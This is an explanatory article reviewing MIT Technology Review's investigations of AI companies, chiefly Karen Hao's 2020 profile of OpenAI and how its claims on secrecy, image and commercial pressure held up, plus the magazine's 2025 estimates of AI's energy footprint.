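# MIT Technology Review's investigative reporting on AI labs since Karen Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI

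## What did Karen Hao's 2020 profile of OpenAI report, and how was it made?

MIT Technology Review is a magazine about technology and its effects on society, owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On 17 February 2020 it published Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), a profile of the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT. Hao wrote that she had found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI told the public and how it worked in private. In her account, competition with other labs and a growing need for money had weakened the founders' original ideals, above all openness. "Misalignment" also has a technical meaning in AI research, where a system is "aligned" if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. OpenAI had promised to build AI that was aligned in this sense.

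Hao covered AI for the magazine and was, by her own description, very early in her career. She later became its senior AI editor and then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, according to her biography from the German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. She said in PBS's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, an interview about her 2025 book, that no journalist had profiled OpenAI before.

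### OpenAI from 2015 to 2019

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, and to spread its benefits widely. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that they committed to sharing research, code and patents. Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion, but by 2019 OpenAI had raised only about $130 million in donations.

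In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of mission and principles. The Charter stated that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and the directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. If another careful, well-intentioned project came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

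Two other passages in the 2018 Charter matter for the profile. In one, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources". The other covered publishing. OpenAI was then publishing most of its research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. So by 2018 OpenAI had already stopped promising unlimited openness, though the passage names only safety and security, not commercial advantage, as grounds for withholding research.

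On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Critics asked why a lab would announce a tool and then withhold it, and some saw the episode as a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not to Be*. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

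In March 2019, between the first and last of these releases, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Early investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and critics doubted that such a high cap would ever limit anyone. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion. Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), an abridgement of Hao's opening, attributes the investment partly to the appeal of the lab's mission. Hao also reported, as the announcement had not, that part of the money came as credit for Microsoft's cloud computing service.

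### Three days in the office, six months of reporting

Hao told The Nerve, a British news site, that the idea for the profile came from her editor, but Niall Firth, who edited the piece, wrote in 2025 that Hao had pitched it to him. Hao emailed Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director and a former technology journalist, to say that she would be in town for two weeks and to ask whether the company would like a profile. Clark passed her to the head of communications, who offered three days inside the company and interviews with its leaders.

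Hao arrived on 7 August 2019, about two weeks after the Microsoft announcement. Brockman, then chief technology officer, told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access. But staff controlled what she could see and whom she could talk to, which she described to The Nerve as normal for a company but odd for a nonprofit that professed full transparency. At that point she began asking more questions. She learned later that the company had warned employees against talking to her outside the approved meetings. It had also given a security guard her photograph in case she turned up without permission.

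After the visit, Hao began contacting employees on her own. The head of communications emailed to remind her that every interview request had to go through the communications office. Hao declined, saying this would undermine the value of what people told her. The head of communications then asked employees to report any approach from her. Hao also obtained an internal chat message in which Clark praised colleagues for keeping quiet while a reporter was "sniffing around".

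Hao published the profile six months after her visit, having done nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. She did not say how many people fell into each group. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because OpenAI had not authorised them to speak or because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot check what they said. But the restrictions they described match Hao's own experience, some of which she had in writing.

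### The interview with Brockman and Sutskever

Hao first met with Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist. She didn't publish the full account of that meeting until 2025, in her book *Empire of AI*. It best shows how she tested a mission statement, by asking what connected her hosts' examples to their conclusion.

Hao began by asking why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI rather than another problem. Brockman answered that AGI could help with problems too complex for people to solve, citing climate change and medicine. He told her about a friend with a rare disorder whom doctors had sent from one specialist to the next, and said AGI would combine those specialties.

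Hao then asked why this needed AGI. Ordinary AI, built for one task at a time, might also help with diagnosis or the climate, which would weaken the case for the far more ambitious project. Sutskever replied that humans were the bottleneck because they communicate slowly, work slowly and have conflicting incentives, whereas a network of intelligent computers could share its medical findings almost at once. This sounded to Hao like a plan to replace people. She put that to Brockman a few hours later, when they were alone. He disagreed, saying that people build technology to serve people and that AGI would be no different.

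Hao's second line of questioning was about the energy needed to build AGI, since Brockman had given climate change as an example of a problem AGI could help with. Both men agreed that data centres should be as green as possible. Hao said that data centres used 2 per cent of the world's electricity (estimates from the time put it nearer 1 per cent), and Brockman asked whether Bitcoin didn't use about 1 per cent. Hao then said that, as she understood it, OpenAI was betting that it would reach a beneficial AGI, and that this AGI would counteract global warming, before building it made the warming worse.

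Brockman did not want to discuss this at length. He said AI was advancing across the whole field and society was already benefiting. As evidence, he mentioned that Microsoft's market value had risen by $10 billion on the day it announced its investment in OpenAI. He added that the standard OpenAI should hold itself to was to keep making progress.

Within one conversation, the justification had moved from curing the sick and cooling the planet to a rise in a share price. Neither man estimated how much energy AGI would need or gave a reason to expect the benefit to arrive before the harm. The bet could still be a good one, because a cheap source of clean energy, if AGI did deliver one, could make up for a great deal of electricity use. But in 2019 the two people best placed to defend the claim to a reporter had no worked-out defence of it. This account comes from Hao, who chose which parts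 to tell and told them in a book highly critical of the company.

### Loyalty and pay

In the profile, Hao described the Charter as "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it". TNW's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) also picked up on the religious language, quoting her remark that Brockman recited the document "like scripture". Hao had seen him do this over lunch, where he told her he knew the lines because he had spent so long getting them right.

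The claim about pay rests on an OpenAI spreadsheet that listed what was expected of technical staff at each level of seniority, with columns for engineering skill, research direction and culture. The culture entry for level three was "You understand and internalize the OpenAI charter." At level five, employees had to make sure that their own projects and their teammates' were consistent with the Charter, and at level seven they had to hold others in the organisation to it. This is good evidence that the Charter counted in deciding someone's level, and therefore their salary, but the spreadsheet doesn't show how much it counted or whether anyone ever lost money over it.

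A second document was a set of questions and answers that the leadership wrote to calm employees, after the change to a capped-profit company had unsettled many of them. One question was "Can I trust OpenAI?", and the answer began with "Yes".

### Image

During her visit, Hao sat in on a meeting of the policy team, which was preparing a blog post about GPT-2 six months after the model's announcement. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, talked about the "success-story framing" and suggested that the section begin with the ambition of what OpenAI had done. On its own, the scene shows little more than the care any organisation takes in drafting its announcements.

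An internal strategy document argued that OpenAI could influence governments only if people saw it as the most trusted source on AI research, and that it therefore needed other researchers' support. The document advised staff to "explicitly treat the ML [machine learning] community as a comms stakeholder" and to change OpenAI's tone so that it antagonised other researchers only when it meant to. So OpenAI's leaders knew that scientists thought the lab overstated its results, and they planned to deal with this at least partly through communications.

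Hao also reported that OpenAI had begun a documentary about one of its projects, to rival a film about AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's lab DeepMind. OpenAI later handed the documentary to an independent production, which Brockman and his wife helped finance. Hao disclosed that she had agreed to appear in the film, unpaid, to explain the technology.

Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* lists diversity among the problems Hao found. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that women and nonbinary people made up a quarter of its staff of just over 120. Hao looked up 112 employees on LinkedIn and elsewhere and found that the great majority were white or Asian, which she noted was typical of the field.

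### The bet on scale

AI researchers disagreed in 2019 about what AGI would take. Some thought the necessary techniques already existed and only needed to be combined and scaled up. Others thought deep learning, the field's main method, would never be enough. Hao wrote that most researchers were somewhere in between, but that OpenAI sided almost entirely with the first group and had made most of its breakthroughs by putting far more computing power into ideas from other labs.

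Brockman and Sutskever denied that this was their only strategy. Dario Amodei, then research director and later a founder of the rival lab Anthropic, described a portfolio of bets, with different teams working on areas such as language and robots. Hao countered by pointing to a team called Foresight, which trained existing algorithms with more and more data and computing power to see how far performance would rise. The results persuaded the leadership that its approach was right.

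In January 2020 the team posted a paper on the work. The description fits *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, which came out that month. They found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. When model size and data are chosen well, the error is roughly proportional to C to the power −0.05, where C is the computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. The gains are small for the money but predictable, so a lab can use the curve to judge what a much larger model will achieve before paying for it.

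Hao opened the profile with a yearly vote in which employees guessed when AGI would arrive. She reported that half the lab thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. She did not give the number of voters or the wording of the question, and she noted that estimates differed widely and that staff mostly treated the vote as a bit of fun. The vote is a fair sign of the mood in the office, but not a reliable forecast.

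### Secrecy

OpenAI had kept the Foresight results secret for about six months. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those who left signed non-disclosure agreements. Hao wrote that OpenAI did this because it regarded the knowledge as its main competitive advantage. She added that other researchers had posted a paper with similar findings a month before OpenAI did.

Another project was still secret when the profile appeared. Unnamed sources described it to Hao as the culmination of four years of research, a system that would learn from images, text and other data using enormous computing power. OpenAI had assigned a small team to it and expected other teams to join. The leadership kept interns out of the meeting where it announced the project to the company. People familiar with the plan told Hao that the leaders considered it the most promising route to AGI. She cited no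 document for any of this, so the account depends on how well her sources knew the project.

When Hao asked about the secrecy, a spokesperson pointed her to the Charter's passage on publishing less for the sake of safety, and said that OpenAI reviewed each release for the harm it might do. This is a reasonable defence of the decision on GPT-2, since the worry was that people would use the model to produce false or abusive text in bulk. It fits the Foresight results much less well, because a propagandist can't use a curve relating error to computing power. One can argue that the curve is dangerous in another way, since rival labs learn from it that spending more will work, which speeds up the race, but Hao attributed the secrecy to competitive advantage.

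OpenAI has also given both motives for the same decision. In 2020 it decided to sell access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and keep the model itself private. In a later comment to a US government agency, it repeated the reasons it had given at the time, which were that the income would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and that it could respond to misuse if the model ran on its own servers. The Charter's passage on publishing provides only for the second reason.

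## How did OpenAI and others react, and which claims held up?

Elon Musk reacted first, posting three short tweets on the day the profile appeared. He wrote that OpenAI "should be more open", that he had no control over the lab and little insight into it, and that his confidence in Dario Amodei on safety was "not high". In the third tweet he called for regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, including his own company, Tesla. Holmes reported the criticism for Business Insider in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found* and got no immediate comment from OpenAI.

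Musk's tweets drew attention to the profile but add little evidence for its claims. He had resigned as OpenAI's co-chair two years earlier, in February 2018, and by his own account knew little about what went on inside the company. As Holmes noted, Musk had also said that Tesla's AI teams competed directly with OpenAI.

### Altman's email to staff

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the profile in an email to employees, which became public five years later when Hao quoted from it in *Empire of AI*. He called the article "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He accepted as fair its criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, and proposed adjusting OpenAI's public messaging in response. He defended the changes Hao had described, including the new company structure and greater confidentiality, as ways of adapting. He also suggested presenting OpenAI's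 planned API, which would let outside programmers use its models over the internet, as a form of openness.

Altman was most concerned that someone had leaked internal documents, and he told staff that the company had opened an investigation. He thought Musk had been wrong to criticise Amodei, and he assured employees that Amodei's work and AI safety were critical to the mission. But he did not want a public fight. OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for the next three years.

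Although Altman had reason to tell his staff that Hao was wrong about OpenAI, he didn't dispute her central point. He conceded a gap between perception and reality, which was narrower than her charge because such a gap can also mean that the public has an outdated picture of a lab that changed for good reasons. But his response supports what she wrote about OpenAI's concern with its image. She had reported on a strategy document that presented other researchers' distrust as a communications problem, and Altman responded to her article as a communications problem too.

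Hao chose which parts of the email to quote. Shortly before her book came out, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two books about the company and himself, neither of them hers, and complained about people intent on "twisting things". He didn't name Hao or mention the email.

### The case against the profile

Outsiders were sometimes harsher on Hao than Altman was. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that the profile had the tone of a hit piece but contained no actual hit. He had criticised OpenAI before, so he is hard to dismiss as a partisan.

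Effective altruists argued about the profile online. They try to work out how to do the most good, and many see advanced AI as a grave danger. One accused Hao of betraying OpenAI and advised people not to trust her again. Another suspected an editor of making the headline and tone harsher. A third wanted to hold both the writer and the magazine responsible, reasoning that journalists would be more charitable if they lost invitations and information after writing hostile articles. OpenAI's three years of silence was a penalty of that kind. But such penalties punish accurate unfavourable articles as much as unfair ones.

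Other participants in the discussion agreed with the substance of Hao's criticism. One thought her tone was more accusing than her content, but found two of her points reasonable. The first was that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness, and most of them would never learn that the lab's Charter had qualified the promise. The second was that much of OpenAI's publicity was exaggerated. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment, it said the two companies would develop a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", without an "attempt" or a "we hope". Someone replied that critics made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM's medical AI and the makers of self-driving cars. That is true, but it doesn't weaken Hao's criticism, because she was judging OpenAI against its own promises.

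Another reader was more troubled by the working culture and saw a risk of burnout. Hao had described employees who talked about their jobs through meals and treated AI research as an identity.

Kambhampati had a point about the lack of a scandal, since Hao did not report a crime or a dangerous release. She claimed that OpenAI's conduct did not match its image, and fairly ordinary documents can establish that. But she went beyond the documents when she called OpenAI "obsessed" with secrecy, image and loyalty. They show only that its leaders cared a great deal about all three.

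### Was the secrecy a safety measure?

OpenAI's defenders could point out that the 2018 Charter had warned that safety concerns would reduce the lab's publishing. They could also argue, more ambitiously, that a lab that expects to discover something dangerous should practice keeping secrets beforehand by withholding harmless results. On this view, withholding them looks like a betrayal only to people used to the openness of academic science.

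It is hard to believe that OpenAI withheld the Foresight team's scaling results to keep rivals from learning that scale works, because it published them in January 2020, after a delay of about six months. In May it also published a paper on GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* showed that GPT-3's results continued the curves OpenAI had published in January. The delay makes much more sense as a way to keep a head start, which is the motive Hao reported.

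An older email also complicates Hao's story. In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's public launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other leaders that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought "it's totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk.

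The email helps OpenAI because it shows that the founders planned to restrict publication before there was a commercial product to protect. It is also awkward for OpenAI, because the public heard about the openness but not the plan to end it. The gap Hao found was real, but it was older than she thought, and competition and money only partly caused it.

Later evidence mostly supports Hao's claims about secrecy. Gizmodo reported on former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen's account of working there, describing an intense, secretive culture with limits on what engineers could discuss. OpenAI has kept its most capable models to itself, but it never became completely closed. Anyone can download several of its models, including two language models called gpt-oss, the speech recogniser Whisper and the image classifier CLIP.

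### The undisclosed project

Hao's unnamed sources had described a secret system that would use enormous computing power to learn from images, text and other data. Two months after the profile, the public forecasting site Metaculus asked its users *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (2020). Ninety people answered, and their median guess was 11 June 2021. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "ambiguous", so no date counted as correct.

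GPT-3, the first candidate, had the computing power but learned from text alone. A better match came in January 2021, when OpenAI announced two programs, as Axios' *A new AI model draws images from text* (2021) reported. DALL-E produces a picture from a written description, and CLIP sorts pictures into categories given in words. Both combine images with text, but Hao's sources had described a single program, and neither covers the "other data". Her sources were right about the direction of OpenAI's research, but the existence of a single project remains unconfirmed.

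GPT-3 is stronger evidence for another claim in Hao's profile, that OpenAI made progress by putting far more computing power into existing ideas. Gwern said GPT-3's design dated from early 2018 and was obsolete, and he attributed its new abilities to its size. GPT-2 had learned common language tasks such as summarising, but GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Gwern also noted that OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or press campaign, which is slight evidence against the picture of a lab constantly working on its image.

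### Money

Hao's claim about commercial pressure has the best support, some of it from OpenAI's own files. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), published in response to Musk's lawsuit, includes emails and a timeline that trace the pressure back to 2017.

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. By July 2017 he still thought several key ideas were missing, but he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He expected that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*, OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure by the time of its 2025 restructuring. That is 140 times $10 billion, although the larger figure covers the computing for a whole business.

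The same emails weaken Musk's position as a critic. According to OpenAI's timeline, he agreed in summer 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, then demanded majority ownership and full control. In December 2018, after he had left, he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

All this shows that OpenAI needed money, which Hao never disputed. She claimed that the need had worn down its ideals. The most direct evidence for that came in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They drew on internal memos and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei kept while at OpenAI, according to Tech Brew.

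The notes concern the Charter's promise to stand aside for a careful rival closer to AGI. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this promise at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it included a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and a colleague then confirmed it. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember this.

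Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, and his view that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" is debatable. Microsoft's right to block a merger would not have stopped OpenAI from standing aside or helping a rival in some other way. But OpenAI had given its largest investor a say over the most unusual promise in its Charter about two months before Hao visited its office. Hao didn't know about the provision, which confirms her claim more directly than anything in her article. It also makes Musk's tweet look misjudged, because Amodei, whose commitment to safety Musk doubted, had been the one fighting for the safety clause.

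The New Yorker also reported a dispute over the creation of the capped-profit company. According to notes taken at the time, board member Holden Karnofsky voted against it because he thought it seriously undervalued the nonprofit's share. The minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI said that several employees remembered him abstaining. The notes and minutes contradict each other, and Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law, so the episode is weak evidence.

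OpenAI began selling access to its models through the API in June 2020, four months after the profile. This confirms that commercial work was close when Hao was reporting, and Altman's email shows that he already planned to describe the product as openness. OpenAI went much further in October 2025, when it replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a for-profit company in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent. The Foundation still has a governing role, but all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. The restructuring loosely fits the 2020 claim because OpenAI kept moving in the direction Hao described, but it can't prove what drove the lab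 in 2019.

### Candour

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days. The dismissal does not bear on Hao's 2020 claims, because she had written about what OpenAI told the public and had not accused Altman of deceiving his board.

Much of the New Yorker investigation has the same limitation. One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of Altman's alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying". Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that neither Sutskever's memos nor Amodei's notes contained a single conclusive piece of evidence, only many smaller alleged deceptions. thezvi, a severe critic of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but that Farrow and Marantz sometimes arranged facts to look suspicious.

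An episode closer to Hao's subject began in 2023, when OpenAI publicly promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which was to work out how to control far more capable AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. She told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which the company denies. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

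Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". Hao had described a lab that used its mission to keep employees loyal, and here a public promise about safety seems to have had the same effect. The episode fits her account loosely, since it happened three years after she published. Her report that the Charter was "so sacred" that it affected pay may no longer describe the company. According to Tech Brew, insiders told The New Yorker that the Charter had stopped guiding OpenAI's behaviour.

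### Musk v. Altman

In a 2024 lawsuit, Musk made a version of Hao's argument. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business to enrich themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped. MIT Technology Review published weekly coverage of the trial, which was held in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

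On 18 May, after three weeks of hearings and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk's lead lawyer responded to the verdict by saying "Appeal", though his team said in court that it had not decided what to do.

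OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit, but the verdict doesn't show whether Hao was right. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors did not decide whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken promises to him. Even a ruling on that question would have concerned only Musk's rights as a donor, and a lab can meet all its legal obligations to donors while still giving the public a misleading picture of itself.

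The evidence from Musk's lawsuit is more useful than the verdict for assessing Hao's claims. Musk's lawyers relied on private notes that Brockman wrote in late 2017, while the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure. He worried in them about declaring a commitment to the nonprofit, because the declaration would turn out to be a lie if they switched to a for-profit form a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. The notes concern what the founders told Musk, so they support Hao only indirectly. But they show that Brockman, one of the two men she interviewed, had seen the risk of a gap between OpenAI's statements and its actions almost two years before she asked him about the mission.

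## What did the magazine's later investigations of AI companies find?

Hao went on to investigate Google and Facebook, both much larger than OpenAI. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said she had resigned, and Gebru said she had been fired. Within days, Hao got the unpublished paper from the linguist Emily Bender, one of its authors, and described its contents. The paper warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text, and write so fluently that readers assume they understand what they write. Google's head of AI had told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, and outsiders could now judge that criticism from Hao's article. In March 2021 she reported on Facebook's Responsible AI team, which worked mainly on making algorithms fair to different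 groups of users. She found that the team had done little about misinformation and polarisation, because serious measures against them would have slowed the company's growth.

Like the OpenAI profile, both articles depended on documents and people willing to talk. For two 2025 investigations, the magazine's reporters got their main evidence by running AI models and recording the results.

### The energy behind one query

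In May 2025 James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart published *We Did the Math on AI's Energy Footprint* after six months of work. They began by asking how much energy it takes to answer a single query. They interviewed 24 experts and read hundreds of pages of forecasts, according to the official translation in MIT Technology Review Japan's *パワー・ハングリー* (2025). But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not give them useful figures, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a post also titled *We did the math on AI's energy footprint* (2025).

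The companies treat the size of their models, the data centre that answers a query and the source of its electricity as trade secrets. This makes it harder to plan power supplies. Data centres already used 4.4 per cent of US electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that by 2028 AI alone might use as much electricity as 22 per cent of American households.

The reporters therefore turned to open models, which anyone can download and run on a chip with a power meter. For text they used Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The energy measurements came from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark run by researchers at the University of Michigan. The prompts included planning a trip to Istanbul and explaining quantum computing.

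Multiplying the chips' measured power by the time a response takes gives the energy they use. For the largest Llama model, the average was 3,353 joules per response. The reporters doubled this to cover cooling, ordinary processors and other equipment, which gave 6,706 joules, or 1.86 watt-hours at 3,600 joules per watt-hour. A microwave oven uses that much in about eight seconds.

| Output | Model | Joules | Watt-hours |
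|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6,706 | 1.86 |
| Image, standard quality | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2,282 | 0.63 |
| Image, higher quality | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 4,402 | 1.22 |
| Short video, 8 frames a second | CogVideoX, older version | 109,000 | 30 |
| Five-second video, 16 frames a second | CogVideoX, newer version | 3,400,000 | 944 |

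Even the higher-quality image took less energy to generate than a text answer from the largest Llama model, though intuition might suggest the opposite. An image model starts from random noise and refines it in steps, and the higher-quality image took about twice as many steps as the standard one.

Doubling was a rough correction. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Michigan group, put the chips' share of a data centre's energy at 50 to 70 per cent. That implies multiplying by between about 1.4 and 2, so the reporters' factor was at the top of the range.

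The figure for the newer video model is the most doubtful. The figure for the older model is well supported, because Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, measured about 25 watt-hours for a video from CogVideoX-5B. They also found that energy use grows roughly with the square of the total number of pixels generated. The magazine's newer model was probably CogVideoX 1.5, which generates about 1.6 times as many frames, each with three times as many pixels. That makes 4.9 times as many pixels in all, which would take about 24 times the energy, so the magazine's reported increase of about thirtyfold is believable.

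But Chung and colleagues tested a set of video models that included CogVideoX 1.5, and the one that used the most energy, a different model, used 1.16 million joules of chip energy per video. Doubling that gives 2.3 million, still about a third less than the magazine's 3.4 million joules (944 watt-hours). They ran each model in its most energy-efficient configuration, which may explain some of the difference. Generating an AI video does seem to use hundreds of times as much energy as a chatbot's answer, but the magazine's figure is probably too high.

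### Did OpenAI and Google confirm the estimates?

In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. Two months later, Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. The magazine's project was a finalist for a technology reporting award, and its entry on the awards site, Online News Association's *Power Hungry*, describes both disclosures as having "validated" the project's conclusions.

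The two companies' figures do little to confirm the magazine's estimates. Both fall between its lowest and highest estimates for text, but the highest is 59 times the lowest, so almost any plausible figure would have. The article had also warned that its numbers "cannot serve as a proxy" for ChatGPT's energy use, and if so, a figure for ChatGPT can't confirm them. Neither company released anything on images or video, where the magazine's most striking results were.

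The disclosures are hard to compare even with each other. Altman gave an average, which a few very long answers can raise, while Google gave a median, which they hardly affect. Elsworth and colleagues complained that Altman had not explained what he counted or how. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) treats both figures as rough points of comparison, because their workloads and definitions are not exactly known.

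O'Donnell and Crownhart had cited an estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per ChatGPT message from the research group Epoch AI. They cautioned that it rested on assumptions nobody could verify, and said the experts they consulted thought the true number was, if anything, higher. Altman's figure was only 0.04 watt-hours higher, which counts mildly against the magazine on this point.

Newer figures for the same model offer a fairer test of the magazine's estimate. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated that the largest Llama 3.1 model uses 0.39 watt-hours per query, including overhead, when it runs on busy, well-tuned servers. The magazine's estimate was nearly five times that. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low numbers, but they also cite a newer version of the Michigan benchmark in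 which the chips alone used 0.21 watt-hours, compared with 0.93 in the magazine.

Batching, or answering many people's requests at once, probably explains much of the gap. It spreads the server's energy use over all the requests, and Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per word of output to between a fifth and a third of what smaller batches use. So the magazine's figure for its largest text model was a fair measurement of one setup in early 2025, but a poor estimate of what a large commercial service would use.

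Doubling the AI chips' energy use to estimate the total held up better. In Google's data centres, the total was 1.72 times what the chips used. Google loses unusually little power to cooling, so a factor of 2 is reasonable for a less efficient operator.

Emissions are harder to check. The magazine found that data centres use electricity that is 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the US average. Google reported 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt, but it subtracted the clean energy it buys elsewhere. At the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply its data centres, generating the electricity for a prompt would emit about 0.08 grams.

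Any single figure also goes out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Meanwhile, models began to write out long reasoning before answering, and Oviedo and colleagues estimated that such queries use a median of 3.9 watt-hours, twice the magazine's highest figure for text. In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimated that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent developing the model. AI agents use far more because they carry out longer tasks.

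### The 2.9 kilowatt-hour day

O'Donnell and Crownhart gave the example of someone running a marathon to raise money for charity. The runner asks an AI model 15 questions and makes ten attempts at a flyer image and three at a five-second video. These requests use about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to run a microwave for more than three and a half hours.

Andy Masley, a blogger who had argued that people worry too much about their own chatbot use, found the example "drastically misleading". He showed in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that the three videos account for 98 per cent of the total energy. The questions take about 28 watt-hours and the images 12, together enough to run a microwave for about three minutes. He accepted the magazine's measurements and praised most of the article, but objected that readers would come away feeling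 guilty about using chatbots, when the figures were a reason to avoid generating videos.

He was right about the example. The reporters could have fixed it with one sentence giving the videos' share, and they must have had that number, since they needed it to calculate the total. The video figure is also the one most likely to be too high. TechRadar's headline, *You'll be as annoyed as me when you learn how much energy a few seconds of AI video costs*, suggests that at least some of the press noticed where the energy went.

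The article contains a partial answer to Masley. O'Donnell and Crownhart wrote that tallies of AI's energy use often end in scolding individuals, which misses the larger decisions that governments and companies are making about power supplies. They also wrote that ordinary users aren't responsible for most of the demand. But the marathon runner example is the kind of individual tally they had warned about. One of them replied to Masley on LinkedIn, and Masley called the replies welcoming and specific but didn't record their content.

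Masley also disputed the idea that outsiders have "little to go on" without disclosure. He assumed that Microsoft and OpenAI had the equivalent of 800,000 H100 chips, each drawing 700 watts around the clock, and used them only to answer a billion ChatGPT queries a day. Each query would then take 13.4 watt-hours, and he concluded that the real figure must be lower. The calculation leaves out cooling and the rest of the data centre, so it isn't quite the upper limit he took it for, but it does show that outsiders can work out useful limits without disclosure.

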